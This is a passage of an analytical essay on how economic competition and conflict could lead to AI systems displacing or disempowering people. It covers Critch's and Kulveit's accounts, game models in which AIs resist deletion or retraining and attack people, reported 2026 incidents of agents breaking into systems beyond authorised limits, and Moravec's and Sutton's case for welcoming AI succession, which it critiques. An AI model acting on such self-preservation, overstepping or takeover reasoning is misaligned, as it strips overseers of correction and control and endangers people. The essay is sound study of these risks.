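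*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. On its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

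Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on firms to rely on AI instead of people. Close human oversight is slow. A company can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee, and it pays no social security contributions for the AI. Firms may also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which leaves the firms more dependent on AI before it can do the whole job. People could use the state to resist, but companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence it.

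The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Suppose companies that delegate grow by 10% a year and cautious ones by 5%, and each group starts with half the market. After 47 years the delegating companies have 90% of it, although the cautious ones are ten times their original size. People who depend on the cautious companies could be much richer and still have little say in what the economy does. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines have bid up the price of land and energy. This outcome is much harder to establish, because people with a small share of a vast economy could still buy food unless prices rose faster than their incomes or somebody took their property.

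### A robust process with no mind of its own

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, asked what these stories have in common. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

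In Critch's main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate most make deals fastest. They begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can mine, build and repair everything they need without outside help. People receive many cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise what is happening, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water or oxygen that people need.

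In one variant of Critch's story, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more still pushes toward it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, commented that the roles in a market explain such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Gilbert therefore recommended checking for monopolies, unions and effective regulators.

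Such a process resembles a machine that is hard to stop but has no intelligence. If a government closes the most ruthless company, a rival can take over its customers. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, like a thermostat, and warns against treating it as an agent. The process is still mechanical in a very fast version he describes, where automated organisations build factories that each start five more a day until their resources run out. He notes that grey goo is an even faster variant.

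Unlike grey goo, which would keep spreading even if everyone on Earth wanted it to stop, a race between companies ends if all of them agree to end it. Critch points out that it can be easier to persuade a whole group to skip a restaurant than to persuade one person to leave the group. The Production Web stops being vulnerable to such an agreement only when the companies no longer need people.

Who fills a role can also matter. Critch imagines two countries that deter each other with systems for detecting attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert officers who have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. But a different officer in Stanislav Petrov's place in 1983 might have passed on the false alarm as real. Critch calls these processes only "somewhat agnostic" about who carries them out.

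### Companies that act on a machine's behalf

If AI systems have no lasting drives, somebody else has to keep them running and growing. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues that their owners already do this. Estep says language models have no fixed goal because their goals come and go with each user. But AI companies protect the models from theft and interference, improve them, and buy chips and electricity for them, much as instrumental convergence predicts a capable planner would do for itself. He expects the models to take over this work gradually, and compares them to a self-driving car that learns from its driver until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

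Estep points out that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure shows how much of the coding Claude does, but control also includes the power to change or stop a system, and the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers had lost either power. Estep worries that engineers could later end up approving code they can no longer follow and so cannot really check, and that a company might not want to switch off a system that runs critical infrastructure.

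Bostrom and Critch want people to change the conditions of competition. Estep suggests helping the major AI systems merge, perhaps into a singleton, and having people merge with AI too. Merging the systems would end the race, but if the merged system went wrong, nobody would have a rival system to turn to.

### What can stop competition from deciding

Competition does not decide the outcome if someone is strong enough to set rules for all the competitors. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked the British government to restrict child labour in their industry. They said they deplored the practice but could not end it by agreement among themselves. Karl Marx quotes their petition in *Capital* (1867) as evidence that competition left employers no choice. Parliament extended its factory laws to the potteries in 1864. The owners were in much the same position as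 the two firms in the game, and the law changed what each stood to gain.

Independent states have no parliament above them, but they can make agreements that punish cheating. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out almost 99% of the controlled substances. The agreement was unusually easy to keep because manufacturers found substitutes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the major powers from building new battleships for most of a decade, but it had no means of enforcement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the naval arms race resumed when the limits expired two years later.

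An early lead can also matter more than quality. In 1845 a British commission compared Isambard Kingdom Brunel's railway track, about seven feet wide, with the narrower track most companies used. Trains on Brunel's track were faster in the trials. But Britain already had about 1,900 miles of the narrower track and only 274 miles of his, and in 1846 Parliament required the narrower track for most new lines. The first AI system to run a country's banks or power grid might be similarly hard to replace, even if a safer one appeared later.

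Selection also requires differences between competitors and enough time for those differences to matter. If every company delegates to the same degree, none gains an advantage from it. If the advantage is small, a war, a new law or a new technology may change the conditions before the cautious companies have fallen far behind. Chance matters most when there are few competitors. With only three or four leading AI companies, one fraud or lucky discovery could outweigh years of slightly faster growth.

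Control might also end up divided between humans and AI systems. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Christiano's post, imagined that AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. If the states were evenly matched, AI-controlled and human-controlled states might both persist. But Shulman thought intermediate outcomes were generally unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI could use it to build better AI and undo earlier mistakes, while people who had lost that ability would lose nearly everything.

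None of these conditions guarantees that people keep control, because a singleton could be an AI, and an early lead could belong to a system nobody can stop.

### Whether delegating means losing control

People can hand over decisions without losing control. Shareholders, for example, leave almost every decision to managers but can still replace them. In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano asked why AI should be different, since a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate as fully and trade as quickly as its rivals, and would still use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. He thought protecting what people value would reduce efficiency very little. If it lowered a company's annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, a rival that started at the same size and avoided this reduction would need about 700 years to become twice as large as the company.

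Critch replied that the loss might be much greater early in the race. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to consult it less. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, so every board gets less of what it wants even though its system obeys instructions.

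Christiano's objection is stronger for some kinds of control than for others. A board that reviewed each of 1,000 deals a day would cripple its company, which would quickly fall behind competitors. Keeping the power to dismiss the system is only a small disadvantage while somebody else can do its job. It becomes a large one once the company has no staff who remember how, and firms that stop training people may reach that point without deciding to. Human control may therefore depend less on how many decisions people delegate than on whether they maintain an alternative to the system.

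Owners and customers also have reasons to prefer systems they can control. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions, and companies are held responsible for the damage their systems do. In the game, these preferences increase c. They protect people only from harms that customers notice and care about. For example, a customer who gets a cheap loan may never ask how closely the bank supervises the system that approved it.

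Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out human resistance. He writes that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that economic, political and cultural pressures could defeat the attempt. But they argue only that resistance might fail, and do not estimate how often it would.

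Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Something similar can happen in the delegation game if the danger comes from two unchecked systems reacting to each other. Suppose checking is worth $4 million a year to each firm if both do it, and nothing if only one does. A firm whose rival checks then gets 9 by checking and 8 by delegating. A firm whose rival delegates gets 2 by checking and 5 by delegating. Each firm's best choice depends on what its owners expect from the other, so a widespread belief that nobody can resist delegation could be enough to bring it about. A believable public promise to check could instead lead both firms to check.

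### The evidence from 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the argument well, because the company is no longer committed to accepting the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone.

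There is also evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company suspended part of its training for two weeks after agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). It also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety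 tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The companies did this while their rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Competition evidently does not determine every decision, and owners care whether they can control their systems. But most of the pauses were short, and they followed failures that threatened the companies themselves. In the game's terms, the break-ins temporarily raised c above g. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies react to systems that visibly misbehave than of how they would react to gradual disempowerment, in which the systems work well and nobody has an obvious reason to stop.

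Like the Staffordshire potters, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for restraint that would also apply to their rivals. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one measure it could adopt alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the appeal and promised to match that commitment, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

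Unlike the potters, who got a law, the AI companies have so far received a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that Trump opposed slowing the technology down. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November, but not to limit the pace of development. A company that pauses in October 2026 still has no assurance that its competitors will do the same, and no company has yet had to maintain a pause while a rival pulled far ahead.

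## How conflict and bargaining produce rights

Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they wait for females. In the 1970s the zoologist Nick Davies watched these contests in a wood near Oxford. When a male approached an occupied patch, he and the owner spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left. When Davies tricked two males into treating the same patch as their own, the contest lasted about ten times as long. The butterflies behaved as if the first to arrive was entitled to the patch, even though they have no idea of property.

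Firms, states or AI systems might similarly come to respect one another's possessions only because they would not benefit from taking them. Each would then have a right in the limited sense that the others respect its claim, which does not settle whether they ought to.

### Respect for possession in the Hawk-Dove game

The biologist John Maynard Smith, working at first with George Price, used game theory to explain such restraint. In their Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each averages −1. Two doves each get the resource half the time, so each averages 1.

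Maynard Smith also considered a "bourgeois" rule, under which an animal fights like a hawk if it holds the resource and yields like a dove if it does not. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left, assuming each animal is the owner in half its encounters.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
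| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose at first that there are only hawks and doves. A lone hawk among doves gets 2 while they get 1, so hawks spread when they are rare. Doves also spread when they are rare, because a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while they get −1. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −p + 2(1 − p) and a dove averages 1 − p. The population settles where these are equal, at p = 1/2. Everyone then averages 0.5, half what they would get if all were doves, because fighting uses up the rest.

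In a population that follows the bourgeois rule, each animal has an average payoff of 1, since it keeps the resource when it is the owner and gives way without injury when it is not. A hawk or a dove that enters this population averages only 0.5, so neither can spread. The rule is stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders and have no greater need for the resource. It works because both animals can see who was there first, so each knows what the other will do.

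The opposite rule, under which the owner yields and the intruder takes over, also gives everyone a payoff of 1 and is stable in this game. Maynard Smith's example was a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its hiding place runs into another spider's hole, and the occupant leaves to find a new one. Such a rule is probably rare because nobody keeps anything long enough to make much use of it. The butterflies may not be a pure case of the bourgeois rule, since later researchers found that owners also tend to be warmer or more aggressive than intruders.

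The economist Robert Sugden applied the game to people in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In a later article he described how villagers on the Yorkshire coast shared out driftwood. The first person on the shore after a high tide could gather wood into piles and mark each pile as taken by putting two stones on top. If the owner had not removed a pile after two more high tides, anyone could take it. No law required this, but villagers who respected the stones could expect others to do the same, while ignoring the stones was likely to start a fight.

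### When possession stops protecting the weaker side

The bourgeois rule depends on the harm from an injury exceeding the value of the prize. If the value rises to 6 while the harm stays at 4, two fighting hawks average +1 each. A hawk among bourgeois animals averages 1 when it fights owners and gets 6 when its opponent yields, for an overall average of 3.5. Bourgeois animals average only 3 among themselves, so hawks spread.

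The rule can also fail when one side is much stronger. An intruder that wins a fight with probability q expects to gain q × 2 − (1 − q) × 4, which is positive if q exceeds two thirds. An intruder that wins nine fights in ten gains 1.4 on average by attacking an owner that fights back. The owner would lose 3.4 on average, so it does better to give up what it has.

An AI system might need much less of an advantage. An animal that loses a fight may be crippled, but a program with backups might lose only one of its copies. If the AI loses 0.5 from a defeat instead of 4, it gains on average by attacking whenever its chance of winning exceeds 20%. It could therefore have reason to attack people who would usually beat it.

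At present, people mostly have more power than AI systems. A company that switches off an old model faces no fight or injury, so nothing in the game leads it to respect any claim the model might have. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist or retaliate. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. If AI systems became far stronger than people, the same reasoning would leave people without property.

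Weak people today own things because others defend their claims. An expected penalty above 1.4 would deter the intruder that wins nine fights in ten. But somebody must be strong enough to impose the penalty, and in a conflict between humanity and its machines, the courts and the police would belong to one of the sides.

### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that people and AIs could have reason to attack each other even if both would prefer peace. They consider AIs that have different goals from people, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as people. The AIs need not be conscious.

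Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and because it can expect the police and the government to help the company, it has a motive to disempower people in general. The company gets most of the benefit from shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the risk that it retaliates.

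Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with invented payoffs. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, and ignoring means pursuing one's own goals and leaving the other side alone.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

The numbers reflect four assumptions:

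- a successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used;
- fighting destroys some of those resources;
- attacking is better than having to defend;
- a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the delegation game between two firms. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

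Respecting possession, as the butterflies do, could not solve this problem. In the Hawk-Dove game, an animal that meets an attacker does better to yield than to fight, so the two can avoid a fight if they agree on who yields. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a side under attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by yielding, so neither would yield. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, including chicken, which is another name for Hawk-Dove. They chose theirs partly because it is the hardest to escape. If both sides have terrible weapons, a full-scale war could plausibly leave each worse off than surrender, and in that case their starting point is too pessimistic.

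The game also treats all AIs as one player and all people as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that copies of one system with the same goals might act together. But if several companies' AIs had different goals, some might side with people, and an AI planning an attack would have to consider that other AIs might oppose it too.

### How contracts could make peace pay

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, while still letting people make them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people who exploit an AI under this rule get 3,500 and that the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys. The AI would then obey, because rebelling against people who were ready for it would bring it only 1,000. People would keep to the arrangement because they would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

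This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe. Every improvement in the AI's treatment requires people to give something up, so an AI could expect them to break the promise once keeping it became a burden.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides. An AI could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed it, as corporations already can. It might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce such an exchange, and each completed exchange leaves both sides better off. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

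In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. A side that attacks gives up all later exchanges, so peace becomes more profitable the longer both expect it to last.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade ends early and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if that chance is very small. If trade has a 0.1% chance of ending after each exchange, the expected total is 3/0.001 = 3,000, however long the two sides are willing to continue. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. The risk per contract could easily be that low if the two sides made billions of small contracts, but it would be too high if they made only a few large deals a year.

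They also acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew that trade would stop being worthwhile in a certain year, each would have reason to attack just before then, and therefore to attack before the other did. A widespread forecast that AIs will soon need nothing from people could therefore cause a conflict before the forecast came true.

Even with contracts, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. The other is war, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. That threshold falls to about 9% if trade is worth 5,100. If trade is worth 50,000, trading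 is better unless an attack is almost certain.

Salib and Goldstein think law could help by showing each side what to expect. They recommend granting AIs the rights before AIs are dangerous, while people could still take everything the AIs produce. Giving up some of that income would be a costly and therefore believable sign that people meant to cooperate. The sign would be less convincing if AIs expected people to withdraw the rights once they became inconvenient.

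Studies of human conflict support part of the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade, and a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All of this evidence also comes from people, who could not expect to manage without everyone else.

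### What people would have to offer

Trade protects people only while AIs gain more from trading with them than from taking what they own. The AIs might first trade for land or computers, but that reason for peace would end once they had bought what they wanted. After that, people would have to offer their work instead.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have useful work to offer even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn 1,000 from an hour of computing time. If it used that hour to steer a robot that repairs a server, it would give up the 1,000. A person would take all day to do the repair but would accept goods that cost the AI 200 to provide, so the AI gains 800 by hiring the person. Economists call this comparative advantage. The person's advantage does not disappear as the AI improves, because the AI's time becomes more valuable.

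The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but they do not need advanced chips. Suppose electricity is scarce, the robot uses 5 kilowatt-hours for the repair, and supporting a person for a day takes 50. The AI would do the work itself, and it would gain even more by taking the person's electricity. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in this case, though they suggest that a powerful AI might build enough fusion reactors to end the shortage.

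Comparative advantage means that trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people own property and could live on rent, but only if the AIs respected their ownership.

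Another reason for peace is that war destroys things both sides want. In an example Salib and Goldstein use, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% and people 4%. A peaceful division could then leave people with anything from 4% to 24%, so bargaining can preserve the weaker side's property rights and still leave it with very little.

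People could improve their position by increasing what AIs would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a dead-hand system, like the Soviet Perimeter, that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. This would hurt AIs more than people, who can do most of their ordinary computing without such chips. A false alarm would still be harmful, and an AI able to seize power might also be able to disable the system first.

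Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar result without assuming that AIs reason about people. They begin with Butler's remark that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In their model, AIs that share weights and computers form a lineage and can all fail together. Some lineages spend resources helping people, and people can repair the lineages that helped them.

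Suppose a lineage that helps nobody doubles each generation but keeps 10% of its members in a failure, while one that helps people grows by a factor of 1.8 each generation and keeps 60%. Over four normal generations and one failure, the unhelpful lineage grows by a factor of 2<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 = 1.6 and the helpful one by 1.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.6, or about 6.3. But if the unhelpful lineage learns to repair itself and also keeps 60%, it grows by a factor of 9.6, more than the helpful one.

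Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helpfulness only if AIs depend enough on human repairs and people can tell which AIs helped them. Both conditions can fail over time. A growing number of AIs may share a limited supply of repairs, and checking which AIs deserve repairs takes effort that each person would rather leave to others. Even when some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep people alive. But in the model, AIs that cannot recover without people cannot drive people to extinction, because the AIs decline as people do.

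### Whether rights would end human control

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that AIs with rights "may operate, adapt, and evolve outside of human control". They expect some people to grow attached to AIs that are charming, beg not to be switched off or imitate a dead relative. Those people would campaign to protect the AIs, and switching them off might no longer be a real option. The AIs would gain rights because they were good at winning sympathy, whether or not they suffered or were safe. The three also doubt that people could bargain with AIs that think hundreds of times faster than humans. They compare the AIs' reasons to cooperate with people to people's reasons to cooperate with gorillas.

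Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI could use its property to become more dangerous, but think that rights would usually reduce the risk. An AI that people can easily control gains little from rights, and one that can defeat everyone without losses will ignore rights. Rights matter for the AIs in between, which in the model would attack if they had no rights. For these AIs, rights would increase the risk only if they gave an AI time to become unbeatable.

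This reply depends on the claim that conflict is almost certain without rights. If people could keep such AIs under control for decades, or train them to want what people want, rights would create a danger that might otherwise never arise. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well control would work without rights. The game cannot settle that question because the answer is built into its assumptions.

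The rights Salib and Goldstein propose are also narrower than the ones Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on political rights such as voting. They would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and might require them to record how they use computing power. If AIs could own money, the law could punish them with fines, but they could also pay somebody to copy them in a country that allowed it. Salib and Goldstein expect people to withdraw the rights if AIs did something frightening, but the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe might never include such an event.

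Later proposals differ about which powers people should keep. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that AIs could be legal persons without being free to do as they liked. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and switching an AI off temporarily may do it no lasting harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contends that an emergency shutdown would be no less safe or practical if AIs had rights than if they were mere objects. These arguments are strongest for a pause that people can reverse, and weaker if the danger is urgent and a court must first rule the shutdown lawful.

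*Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI irrevocable ownership of its own weights and the computers it needs. It suggests that AIs would stay loyal to such a system partly because it protected them from one another. This motive could be strong if there were many AIs of similar strength, but weak for an AI that had nothing to fear from the rest. People would also give up more control than under Salib and Goldstein's plan, because their power to change an AI depends largely on being able to alter its weights.

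### How history chooses among stable rules

Nineteenth-century whalers often had to decide who owned a whale that two crews had chased. They met far from any court and could easily hurt one another, so they had good reason to agree on a rule. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes several of their rules in *Order Without Law* (1991). Crews hunting slow right whales gave the animal to the boat whose line was attached to it. Sperm whales often broke the line, so the first crew to harpoon one kept its claim as long as it continued the chase. Off Cape Cod, fin whales sank when killed and washed ashore days later, so the crew that killed the whale owned it and the finder got a small reward.

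The rules all prevented fights, but they gave the whale to different people. The habits of the whales help explain why the rules differed, but a crew had reason to follow the local rule mainly because other crews did. In 1881 a man who found a whale on Cape Cod sold it instead of notifying the whaler who had killed it. A federal judge in Massachusetts upheld the custom and made the buyer pay the whaler, which gave the rule legal force.

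The same is true of the games about AI. Competition rules out some arrangements, such as a right that nobody can enforce and that the stronger side gains by ignoring. It often leaves several others, each of which would last if everyone expected it. Hawk-Dove has one stable rule that favours owners and another that favours intruders, and the game with contracts can settle into either lasting trade or war. Existing laws and past behaviour then determine which outcome people and AIs expect. The law currently treats AI systems as property, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that judges would enforce an AI's contract against the written law, even if the judges thought doing so would make everyone safer.

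## Whether winning a competition gives a right to anything

An arrangement can be stable but unjust. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies, and the slaveholders usually had the law and the better weapons on their side. If AI systems held most of the world's wealth and power, that arrangement might last too. Some writers think people should accept or even welcome it.

### The argument from success

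The full argument begins with the claim that competition produced everything people value, including love, music and the ability to reason about right and wrong. More capable forms of life kept displacing less capable ones, which made the world richer. Humans exist only because earlier apes could not shut out every rival. AI systems more capable than people would continue this process, and people who blocked them would be claiming a protection that no earlier species had. The argument concludes that people should not block them.

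The roboticist Hans Moravec comes closest to saying all of this. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he predicts that robots will take over people's essential work and could soon "displace us from existence". He is not greatly alarmed, because he regards the robots as "mind children" built in humanity's image. He thinks people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

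Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on programs that learn from rewards, takes a milder view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AIs or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present-day people, and encouraged listeners to think positively about it. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". At another event, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued against resisting the rise of AI or giving AIs an inferior status. But he does not seem to think that winning is enough to give AIs a right to take over. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary, and the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he hopes for "decentralized cooperation" between people and AI.

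Sam Altman accepted the evolutionary story but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that people may disappear if they stop being the fittest species. He thought this would in some sense be "the system working as designed", but wrote, "I feel we should fight it".

### Whether evolution means progress

Moravec and Sutton both describe history as progress. Moravec compares the largest brains in the fossil record with the memory of large computers, and estimates that computers have advanced as far each decade as brains did in 100 million years. Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings.

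Even if this history is accurate, it does not show what anyone ought to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The argument from success needs an extra premise, such as "people ought to assist whatever evolution produces". Few people would accept this premise if they saw it stated. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria evolved and do better in hospitals than their ancestors did, but doctors have no duty to let them spread.

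Herbert Spencer defended something close to the missing premise. He wrote in *Social Statics* (1851) that if people are not fit enough to live, "it is best they should die", though he added that sympathy from others could properly soften the process. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this kind of view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "good" cannot simply mean "more evolved", because it makes sense to ask whether a more evolved creature is better, and the answer may be no. If the two meant the same thing, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore also noticed that Spencer often treated pleasure as the real standard, in which case evolution would be good only when it led to more pleasure.

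Moore's test is not conclusive, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O, even though it is. But chemists found evidence for that, and a defender of Spencer would need some comparable reason to think that being good and being more evolved are the same property. Some parasites evolved from more complex ancestors, which suggests that the two properties are different.

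T. H. Huxley made a related point in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Evolution produced cruelty as well as kindness, so he concluded that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Altman's reason for fighting back has the same weakness as Moravec's reason for giving way. Altman appeals to being "a human programmed to survive and reproduce", but the process that gave people a wish to survive may also give rise to machines that replace them, so appealing to it cannot settle which side people should take.

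Huxley argued in a lecture that society should fight the "cosmic process" of struggle and selection. Spencer replied in a published letter, mentioned by the philosopher Andrew Seth in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), and objected that human morality is itself a product of evolution. Huxley accepted this in a note to his essay, but compared morality to the governor on a steam engine, which is part of the engine and still limits its speed. People can therefore resist the outcome of selection while accepting that they are part of nature.

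Moravec's own account also weakens the link between competition and progress. He writes that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex. The most complex designs have grown more complex over time because few competitors exist at that end of the range, so a somewhat more complex design sometimes finds an opening. Bacteria have competed for billions of years and have mostly remained small and simple.

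### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton gives four reasons for thinking that people cannot prevent succession, and Patel accepts them all. Sutton argues that nobody can make decisions for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will then go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

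The fourth reason is the weakest. The most intelligent people do not usually run countries, and an AI's power also depends on the authority and equipment that people give it. Restraint is difficult, as the first reason shows, but governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government. In Platt, *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile, Moravec put the probability of his forecast at 50% or more. He was more certain five years later, when he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms.

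Even if machines were certain to succeed humans, that would not make the outcome good. Everyone will die, but that is no reason for doctors to stop treating patients. The advice not to resist also fits poorly with the claim that resistance is useless. If people cannot stop the machines, resisting will not keep the machines from taking their place, and if people can stop them, succession is not inevitable.

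People might be able to delay succession only by making great sacrifices, and negotiating good terms could then be wiser. Sutton's position allows for this, because he expects succession could turn out well or badly. Moravec also says, in a collection of quotations from his book *Mind Children* (1988), that people can use their foresight to guide evolution, which until now has been blind to the future. Someone who accepted both men's forecasts would therefore have a reason to prepare for succession and try to influence it, but not a reason to welcome every outcome.

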